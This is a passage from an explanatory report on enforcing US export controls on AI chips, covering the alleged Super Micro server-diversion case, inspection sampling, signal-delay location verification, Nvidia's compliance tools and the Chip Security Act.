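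BIS had only 11 of these officers abroad as of 2025, according to congress.wiki's summary of a bill that would post at least 20. Each officer would therefore have averaged about 147 checks in the year, or three a week, while also advising businesses and foreign governments. BIS has asked for money to add 40 officers, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*. At the same pace, 51 officers could make about 7,500 checks a year, but these would have to cover every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

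In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification, or about one in 10,000. Most exports are ordinary goods that nobody needs to visit, so the low rate is easier to excuse than the poor follow-up. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS had never carried out 23 of the 642 verifications it selected over five years, and its managers learned this only from the auditors. After 13 checks with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on BIS's watch list. The database could not alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. The audit did not cover South-East Asia, where many AI servers go, but BIS uses the same database to track its checks there.

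Staff of the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports for the Commerce Department, carry out some checks. A 2025 GAO study of firearms exports found that neither agency had guidance on keeping these potentially conflicting duties apart. Someone whose main job is to help American firms find buyers may be reluctant to report one of those buyers as suspect.

### When the seller inspects

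Sellers have some advantages as inspectors. They know which servers they shipped and what the machines look like inside. They can also make access a condition of sale and stop supplying a customer that refuses it.

A seller that discovers a diversion loses a customer and may have to explain its past sales to BIS. The local salespeople who make many of the post-delivery visits have the least reason to find a problem. Companies further up the supply chain also have a reason not to find one. Super Micro accounts for about 9 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, so strict checks on Super Micro's customers could reduce Nvidia's sales.

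The threat of punishment gives sellers a reason to be strict. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, for exports to a company on the Entity List. Super Micro's shares fell more than 20 per cent in early trading after prosecutors charged its co-founder. But such losses fall on the company, often long after the sale, so they matter more to senior managers than to the person inspecting the warehouse.

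Sending checkers from another part of the company does not fully solve this, if Taiwanese prosecutors are right about the B300 servers that went to China. Nvidia and Super Micro inspected the buyer's server room on 10 September 2025. *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports the prosecutors' claim that an Nvidia manager in Taiwan misled Nvidia's checkers. He allegedly knew that the buyer was passing off a price quotation as a lease and that the room could not support the 130 servers on order. He also allegedly asked Nvidia to speed up the deal before the review had finished.

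The checkers could have asked the landlord whether the lease was real, but that might not have helped, because prosecutors have also charged the landlord's project manager. The manager denies the charge and says customers in the industry commonly move their servers. Customs officers did better than the site inspectors. They required an export licence for the last 56 servers, and a defendant gave himself away by applying with false documents.

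### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice-president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants directed executives of a South-East Asian company to order servers as if for the company's own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and often shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. The South-East Asian company then allegedly had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked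 boxes and send them to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of goods reached China in late April to mid-May 2025 alone. Licences for South-East Asia under the AI Diffusion Rule were due to begin in mid-May, and Liaw had allegedly written in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A rush of orders before a new rule is weak evidence by itself, because honest customers also rush to order.

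The conspirators allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing its servers. Some were in a warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports from the indictment that Sun once allegedly sent photographs and videos of the replicas to an auditor who, instead of inspecting them, was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer.

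Some of the same replicas then reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, according to prosecutors. Reuters' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and says Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which does not establish whether the officer believed it.

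*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD, calls the case "a clear failure of industry self-policing" and asks for stricter due-diligence laws and more money for BIS. If the allegations are true, the August audit supports this view, but a government officer who relies on stickers can make the same mistake as a company auditor.

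The buyer's power supply would have been harder to fake. According to Bloomberg's reporting, as relayed by Engadget, the buyer was OBON, the Bangkok company. Officials think Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked data-centre space, and their estimate that its purchases needed roughly 100 megawatts is reasonable. At the server prices in the Earthmade and Taiwanese cases, $2.5 billion would buy between 4,600 and 8,900 servers. At 10.2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 47 to 91 megawatts before cooling. Even if OBON was ordering servers before its buildings were ready, an auditor should have asked why a young company was leaving expensive machines idle in a warehouse.

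Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and that it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). In August, it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The servers allegedly went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

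In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not prove the case against either of them. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it has moved to March 2027, but this needs to be confirmed from court records.

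### How many servers to check

Suppose a buyer should have 1,000 servers and 50 are missing. An inspector picks servers at random from the seller's shipping list and asks to see each one. The chance that the first is there is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 949 in 999, and so on. The probability that a sample of n servers contains no gap is therefore

(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × ((951 − n)/(1,001 − n))

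A sample must reach 57 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.

If the buyer has replaced each missing server with a substitute, the inspector may mistake a substitute for the real thing, say four times in five. Each substitute then has an n/1,000 chance of being in the sample and a one in five chance of being noticed if it is, so the chance of catching it is n/5,000. The probability of missing all 50 is about (1 − n/5,000)^50. To bring this down to 5 per cent, the inspector must sample about 290 servers.

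In general, for N servers of which m are missing, and an inspector who recognises a substitute with probability d, the sample needed for 95 per cent confidence is roughly

n = (N/d) × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

This comes out one too high in both examples because it simplifies how the sample is drawn. The table gives exact sample sizes for 1,000 servers.

| Servers missing | Sample if the inspector recognises every substitute | Sample if the inspector recognises one in five |
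|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 29 |
| 50 | 57 | 290 |
| 10 | 258 | Not possible; checking all 1,000 gives 89% |

An inspector who recognises every substitute needs to sample only about a fifth as many servers, which has the same effect as hiring five times as many inspectors. An inspector who recognises none of them could check all 1,000 servers and find nothing. Visiting more sites helps when a buyer has many warehouses and the missing servers all belong in one of them. But the inspector still has to recognise the substitutes there, so authenticating each unit matters more than adding visits.

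The top row is closest to what prosecutors allege about Super Micro. If even half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, a reliable test of five chosen at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one replica.

### Ways to make an inspection harder to fool

A cryptographic identity check, or attestation, would do most to improve recognition. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the manufacturer confirms which chip signed it. A replica with a genuine sticker can't produce the signature. The test also identifies the chips themselves, which BIS mainly wants to control, whereas a sticker identifies only the case around them.

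This works only on a running server, so someone must unpack a boxed one and plug it in. The inspector also needs to know that the answer came from the machine in the room and not from a chip elsewhere that received the question over a network. The time the answer takes can help establish this, as the next section explains.

Short notice of an inspection gives a buyer less time to stage anything. In the Super Micro case, it would have been most useful before the August audit, because by December the conspirators allegedly already had the replicas and only had to relabel and repack them.

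Random selection costs almost nothing and stops the buyer from choosing which servers to show. The inspector needs a list of serial numbers from the seller's records, not the buyer's, and permission to open any box. Megaspeed reportedly resisted that. However, random selection does little to detect replicas that all carry the right stickers.

Electricity records come from a utility, which usually has no stake in the sale. A thousand H100 servers draw up to 10.2 megawatts. If 500 were missing, the data centre's bills would probably show it. Fifty missing servers would lower the maximum by only half a megawatt, which could easily be hidden by normal changes in workload. Network records can also reveal missing servers, because replicas exchange no data, but a data centre may have promised its clients not to disclose these records. Neither kind of record helps check servers in storage.

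Independent auditors have no sales targets, but a buyer or seller that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. BIS could choose the auditor and make the seller pay. Even then, an auditor could be as easy to deceive as a salesperson if both checked only the labels on the servers.

### Cost and consent

If finding, unpacking and testing one server takes 15 minutes, a sample of 57 takes about 14 hours and a sample of 290 takes more than 72. The larger sample would take one officer nearly two working weeks, which an officer who makes three checks a week cannot spend on one buyer. The expense is small compared with the value of the goods, since 1,000 servers cost at least $281 million at the Earthmade price. BIS has too few inspectors, which is an argument for making sellers pay for outside auditors.

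American officers need the buyer's cooperation and the host government's consent to enter a foreign building, and more money would not change that. Even close allies refused consent in the 1990s. If the buyer shuts the officers out, BIS rates the check "unverified", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General. A seller can overcome some of these limits with a contract clause allowing visits, but the clause does little once the buyer has the servers and needs nothing more from the seller.

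Foreign investigators also depend on American companies' cooperation. On 13 November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was investigating Super Micro and had received only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The company says it has been responsive.

### Nvidia's commitments of November 2026

Nvidia announced changes to its own checks on 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate. It will require "neocloud" providers (specialist firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, customers can use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia will also continue its post-shipment checks at customers' sites and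 apply the new American remote-access rules worldwide.

The announcement included three senior posts: a chief security officer, a chief compliance officer, and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security. The vice-president will lead a team of former government officials assessing the risks of Nvidia's products and customers. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* calls all three posts new, but Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* describes the chief security officer as an existing post that will now report directly to Huang.

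The compliance officer will report to the board as well as to Huang, and Nvidia is considering outside candidates, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*. This should make it easier to stop a sale that other managers want. The protection is incomplete, since Liaw allegedly deceived Super Micro's compliance team while sitting on its board, and Nvidia will still be inspecting its own customers.

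Fleet Intelligence could do more, because it lets Nvidia and BIS learn about a server without relying on a local employee's report. It dates from 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, roughly as many as Megaspeed alone may have imported, so it still does not cover most of Nvidia's chips. The new requirement will add many, but it does not apply to American buyers, such as the Florida company that allegedly sent A100s to China.

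The tool also can't report on a server that nobody has switched on. A new server that sends no report may be in storage until its data centre opens, or it may have left the country. Nvidia could reduce this uncertainty by giving customers a deadline for each server's first report and sending an inspector to find any server that misses it.

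## Verifying a chip's location from signal delay

Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence to estimate which country a chip is in from the time its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, proposed using delay in this way for export controls. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, researchers developed most such methods for cloud customers who wanted to know whether their data was still in the country named in the contract.

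### From delay to distance

The test times attestation, the identity check that an inspector could also run on site. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the number takes to come back signed with the chip's secret key. The server then checks the signature.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. An unsigned design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends repeating the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeping the shortest result, since congestion only ever makes a message slower. The server then calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

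distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Processing time is how long the chip takes to sign. The server should subtract only the shortest time signing could take, because subtracting too much makes the chip look closer than it is. The examples below subtract nothing, which is the safest choice.

In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 × 3 ÷ 2 = 300 km. Apart from small outposts in the South China Sea, the nearest Chinese territory is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km, a range that includes Singapore, Malaysia and much of China, so it doesn't establish whether the chip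 is in China.

Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, and radio or laser links can come closer to that speed than fibre does. A cautious verifier would therefore use the higher figure:

| Round trip to Singapore | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Does this rule out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
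| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but a test that assumes this speed fails more chips with honest owners than one that assumes the slower speed of signals in fibre. After trying the vacuum-speed test on real internet delays, IAPS thought it might fail more than half of these chips. In one IAPS example, a message from a Tokyo data centre takes about 4.7 milliseconds to reach Osaka, one way. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which IAPS considers enough to rule out China. A message from Shanghai takes about 24 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km and does not rule out China. At vacuum speed, even the Tokyo chip could be 1,400 km from Osaka, a distance that reaches parts of north-eastern China, so its honest owner would fail the test until somebody set up a server closer to Tokyo.

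### What a slow reply means

A chip's owner can delay its replies or route them indirectly, but cannot make them travel faster than light. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore needs at least 25 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shanghai and return. A 3-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shanghai, but a 40-millisecond reply could come from a chip in either city. The test can prove that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside.

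Slow replies are also common for innocent reasons, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a message that travelled about 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. It also found that average delays from Seoul to Shanghai and from Seoul to Bratislava were both around 350 milliseconds, although Bratislava is some nine times as far away. IAPS suggests setting a time limit and treating a chip's location as unconfirmed if its reply takes longer, so an owner gains nothing by adding delay that only makes the chip fail the check.

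*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that to locate a chip, a verifier has to draw a circle around each of several servers, with the chip's distance from that server as the radius, and find where the circles overlap. Smaller circles narrow the possible area, so some methods allow for the usual slowness of the internet. Landmark servers time messages to one another to work out how far a signal normally travels in a given time. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* would set the limit on that distance so that about 95 per cent of observed distances fall within it.

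This makes the estimate more precise but less secure. About one measurement in twenty falls outside the limit anyway, and a chip with an unusually fast private connection may look closer than it is. IAPS notes that published research generally assumes nobody will use such a connection. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company trying to save money on storage, but much less so for a smuggler with servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. For enforcement, the physical limit is better evidence, and an estimated position is more useful as a lead.

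Precision matters most near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds, assuming fibre speed, or about 0.9 milliseconds, assuming vacuum speed. Uncertainty about how long the chip takes to sign could easily use up that margin. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 km apart, so the 3-millisecond reply in the first example doesn't show which of the two cities the chip is in. A chip moved from Malaysia to Singapore without the permit Malaysia requires could still pass.

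### Keys, servers and silent chips

The server measures the distance to whatever device holds the key. If someone extracted a chip's key, another device could answer for the chip while the chip was in a different country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain a suitable key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection of the key would make the results much more trustworthy than they can be with existing chips. IAPS expects even an imperfect test to deter most companies that fear discovery, including shell companies, but not a government that doesn't mind being caught.

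The timed reply also has to come from the right chip. Most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles the messages. That processor must pass on only what the AI chip has signed, and the chip's designers have to stop it from copying the chip's credentials or using them remotely. This is easier with newer products that put the processor and the AI chip side by side.

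The number of servers determines how many chips can pass when they are where their owners say they are. In 2024, IAPS estimated that several dozen servers would be enough for the whole world, with a few for each continent far from China and Russia and roughly one for each large city in East Asia. It put the cost of the scheme at under $1 million for several years. Its later estimate, reported by Transformer, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same range, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' software. Even the upper estimate of $12.5 million a year is only the price of about 44 servers in the Earthmade order.

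The landmark servers need protection too, since anyone who controlled one could report false times. The unsigned design document proposes a method of combining measurements that still works when some of the servers are compromised. Placing servers outside the countries of concern also helps, but makes location estimates less precise for chips near those countries.

The hardest chips to check are those that never respond. The test needs a running chip with a network connection, so Avellar and Grunewald point out that it can't detect diversion in transit or from a warehouse. In the Super Micro case, the servers that were allegedly replaced with replicas would never have been tested.

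A verifier therefore needs a register of chips, with each one's owner and expected location, and a rule for handling chips that don't reply. Under the design document, owners would have to report when they resell a chip or take it out of use. If an owner has 1,000 registered chips and 950 reply from permitted places, the owner has to account for the other 50, whose serial numbers the verifier knows. The rule has to allow for ordinary failures, and the document recommends flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern over hours or days.

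### Tests on chips and networks

IAPS calculated its Japanese examples from public internet measurements and did not test any chips. A later demonstration used Nvidia's H100 with landmark servers rented through Google Cloud Run. It showed that an existing chip could take part in the exchange without new hardware, and that the verifier didn't have to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", and Transformer's account of the demonstration gives no accuracy figures.

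The accuracy figures mostly come from research on ordinary computers. According to the unsigned design document, Kohls and colleagues located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. That would be enough for most export-control purposes, but several of China's neighbours have much sparser networks than Europe's, and accuracy there needs testing, according to the document.

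Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented AI chips. One early attempt used 30 measuring points, the best of which could only place the machine within 3,168 km. The delays alone ruled out distant cities such as Sydney and New York but did not distinguish the provider's claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik.

Results improved greatly with more measuring points. For a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, 169 probes in a public measurement network replied. One reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers discarded it. The rest placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts a firm limit of 79 km on the chip's distance from that probe. For an older V100 with no probe so close, the estimate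 was within 270 km of the claimed site and the firm limit was 298 km. The 44 km and 270 km figures measure agreement with the provider's claims, which nobody checked with a visit.

The two researchers identified each chip by a "fingerprint" rather than a manufacturer's key. The fingerprint consists of tiny differences in how long the chip's parts take to reach memory, which hardly changed in six hours of heavy use. They argue that this also exposes a relay, in which a machine somewhere else answers on the chip's behalf, because that machine would have a different fingerprint. That claim seems too strong. The timed replies for the B200 came from an open network port on the host computer, and a full sweep of the chip's memory takes about 2.5 seconds, far too long to fit into a 0.79-millisecond reply. The certificate puts the timing and the fingerprint in the same record, but does not prove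 that both came from the same place. They also compared chips of two different models, whereas a smuggler would probably substitute one of the same model. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) also explores physical fingerprints for this purpose.

*5G CATS* (2026) proposes detecting relays by timing the chip's responses over a mobile network. Each millisecond of tolerance in the round-trip time leaves room for a relay of about 100 km of fibre. In simulations, round trips without a relay took 27 to 57 milliseconds on an ordinary 5G connection. A verifier that accepted all of them would allow up to 30 milliseconds of slack, enough for a relay of about 3,000 km. A low-delay 5G service reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds. A 300 km relay adds about 3 milliseconds, so the verifier could reject it every time. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real data centre, where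 metal racks may block the signal, and existing servers would presumably need a 5G modem.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves. It collects data on power use, temperature, faults and which chips are present. Nvidia says it can read this data but cannot change anything on the chip, and that its chips contain no tracking hardware or "kill switches". An Nvidia official said the estimate of a chip's location would be about as accurate as those from other internet services, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). That should usually be enough to identify the country of a customer who isn't trying to hide it.

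The software is now free and generally available, and outsiders can inspect the code that runs on the customer's machines. According to Nvidia's post on the release, attestation works by having each chip sign measurements of its own software and settings, which an Nvidia service compares with the expected values daily or on request. Nvidia does not explain in the post how the tool measures location or whether the chip signs the timed reply. Without that signature, the delay would show only where some computer in the customer's network was.

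Fleet Intelligence can attest Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can only monitor the older Hopper generation. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the models in Operation Gatekeeper and several other smuggling cases. The H100 demonstration suggests Nvidia could close at least part of this gap, and the official quoted by The Star said the company was examining options for older chips.

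The industry has been more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said the requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill to make location checks compulsory, were untested and possibly unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Even without that account, Nvidia's own product makes it hard to argue that a basic check is unworkable on new chips. No published test of Fleet Intelligence shows whether the check would withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

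### Other ways to track a chip

| Method | Main cost | Use with existing chips | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Software, and up to about $12.5 million a year for servers | Yes, if the chip has a protected key | Good while the key stays secret; no information about a chip that is off |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and antenna at each site | Only with added hardware | Poor with ordinary signals, better with authenticated ones |
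| Shipment tracker | A device in each consignment and staff to follow it | Yes | Poor once somebody opens the box |
| Renewable licence | Secure hardware and a service to issue licences | Difficult | Potentially strong, if the owner can't bypass the lock |
| On-site audit | Inspectors' time and travel | Yes | Good if the inspector tests the chips, poor if they read only labels |

Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but the signals are weak inside data centres and ordinary ones are cheap to fake. The receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier must trust equipment in the owner's hands. Europe's Galileo system now offers signals that a receiver can authenticate. The unsigned design document suggests using these as a supplement near borders, where delay is least precise, though owners would have to install antennas.

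A tracker in the packaging would cover the journey and the warehouse, which the delay test cannot. But smugglers who repack the servers can leave the tracker behind, so it is most useful when they don't know about it. The shipping company's tracking records cost even less, but they usually end at the declared address, and in many of the smuggling cases the servers did go there before continuing to China.

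On-site audits can cover chips that are switched off, but they take the working hours described in the previous section. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a less laborious substitute in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country. They argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips, which made up about 0.45 per cent of all chips a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips.

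That comparison is too favourable if BIS wants to detect small diversions. An owner of 1,000 chips would normally replace four or five a year. If 50 were missing, a request for five chips would have only about a 23 per cent chance of including a missing one. BIS would have to request 57 to reach 95 per cent, the same number an inspector would have to sample. Returns would work much better against an owner who had diverted half the chips, since a request for five would almost certainly include a missing one. They would also be a good follow-up when particular chips had stopped responding to a delay test.

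Auditors can also reduce travel by using video. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera to particular racks and ask for unplanned actions, such as holding up a code, which makes a recording harder to fake. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit. They recommend checking signal delay continuously, using video to investigate anomalies, and reserving visits for the most serious cases. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that signal-based checks were cheaper than the inspections and sworn declarations that the bill would accept, according to Infobae.

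Under a renewable licence, a chip runs only while it holds a current permission, and it has to prove its location or identity to get the next one. An owner who disconnects the chip loses the use of it when the permission expires, so the verifier doesn't have to search for it. The chip could also check its own position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that times its own messages to a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area, which would reveal less about its owner.

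Existing chips are poorly suited to this, since Nvidia says that no one, including Nvidia, can disable them remotely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers enclosing the chip and an added secure processor in a tamper-proof case. It estimates that development would take one to two years, and that production and installation on existing chips would take perhaps another year.

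Licences also make mistakes more harmful. If a verifier tests every chip hourly and sets its time limit so that an honest chip passes 99.9 per cent of the time, each honest chip will fail about once every six weeks on average. In a data centre with 1,000 such chips, an average of one will fail every hour. *5G CATS* therefore rejects designs in which a chip erases its key after a single failure. It instead proposes short leases, under which a chip that misses a check stops computing until it passes the next one.

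## Requiring location checks by law: the Chip Security Act

Nvidia chose to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, and it can drop that requirement. The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on AI chips sent abroad, whichever company designed them. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed it, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

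### The bill's progress

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. Four Republicans and four Democrats, led by the Republican Bill Huizenga, introduced it in the House a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters needed confidence that chips would not end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

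Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its version of the act on 22 July, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The chip measures gained support in November, after the press linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

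On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve the addition, according to unnamed people cited by the Bloomberg reporter Eastland. They said the Chip Security Act and two related bills had undergone "minimal changes". One related bill would restrict chip sales to China, and the other would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Leaders had not yet published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

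The bill could still be dropped from the package. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to drop a measure that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump has less room to object this time because he wants the military spending in the same package. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

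### How the requirement changed

The first U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* gave the Commerce Department 180 days to start requiring "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered chip or server before it was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) had the same requirement, but directed Commerce to work with the Secretary of Defense on later assessments.

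Neither text named a method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* took this to mean that chipmakers could choose any feasible method, possibly including on-site inspections. That was a generous reading, because the text required products to be "outfitted" with the mechanism, which suggests something installed on the chip or server.

Only exporters with a licence or other authorisation would have had to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. But in 2025 a seller generally needed no licence to send chips to a Malaysian company, so it might have had no duty to report that they had disappeared.

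Drafts in the U.S. House soon became more flexible. A July 2025 draft listed on-site audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms, and another, dated 29 August, extended the deadline to one year. The committee's March 2026 text seems to have followed these drafts. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), it allowed audits, legal declarations or location trackers. The deadline was probably still one year, since the drafts before and after it both set that deadline.

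Huizenga's U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, would have made Commerce study the question before writing a rule. If the president signed such a text on 31 December 2026, the timetable would be:

- **29 July 2027 (210 days):** Commerce reports to Congress on the available mechanisms, their costs and the ones it plans to require.
- **27 September 2027 (270 days):** Commerce publishes a proposed rule.
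- **31 December 2027 (one year):** Commerce publishes the final rule, and the requirement begins.

This leaves about three months to collect comments on the proposal and finish the rule. Commerce would choose the mechanisms and could set different ones for different regions and companies. It could accept audits at the approved site, signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server, or other methods that give "significant confidence". It could also accept periodic declarations from American-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips. The amendment calls these declarations attestations, though they involve no cryptographic proof.

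The June text also changed what a check has to establish. The 2025 bill required the exporter to report any chip that was not at its licensed location. The June text requires verifying whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning an arms-embargoed country such as China or another that Commerce names. A signal-delay test can meet this requirement more easily, because it is better at ruling out China than at telling neighbouring countries apart. But the check might miss a chip that has been diverted to a country not of concern on its way to China.

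| Version | What chips would need, and when | Who chooses the check | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Location verification within 180 days | Commerce sets the requirement but no method is named | Credible signs of a wrong place, wrong user or tampering, promptly |
| March 2026, House committee | A security mechanism, probably within one year | Commerce, with audits, declarations and trackers among the options | Information about chips when Commerce asks for it |
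| June 2026, House amendment | A check for illegal diversion within one year, after a study | Commerce, which may vary it by region and company | Possibly any failure to confirm a chip, after time to fix the fault |
| December 2026, negotiated text | Location tracking or inventory monitoring; deadline not public | Not public | Not public |

Huizenga submitted the June text as an amendment to the House's defence bill, but submitting it did not by itself make it part of the bill. Still, Eastland's description of the negotiated text, which offers a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, is closer to the 2026 versions than to the original.

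### What the budget estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the March text would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It assumed that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

This cost to the government excludes what chipmakers and data centres would spend on the checks. CBO did not treat new licence conditions as a mandate on companies, because exporters already need a licence. It did treat requiring unlicensed companies to provide information as a mandate, and expected this to cost them less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large private-sector mandate.

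The omitted costs depend heavily on which checks Commerce chooses. The upper estimate for a worldwide network of landmark servers was $12.5 million a year, more than CBO's figure for the whole period. None of the published versions specifies who would pay for such a network. Audits need less technology but far more labour.

### Back doors and kill switches

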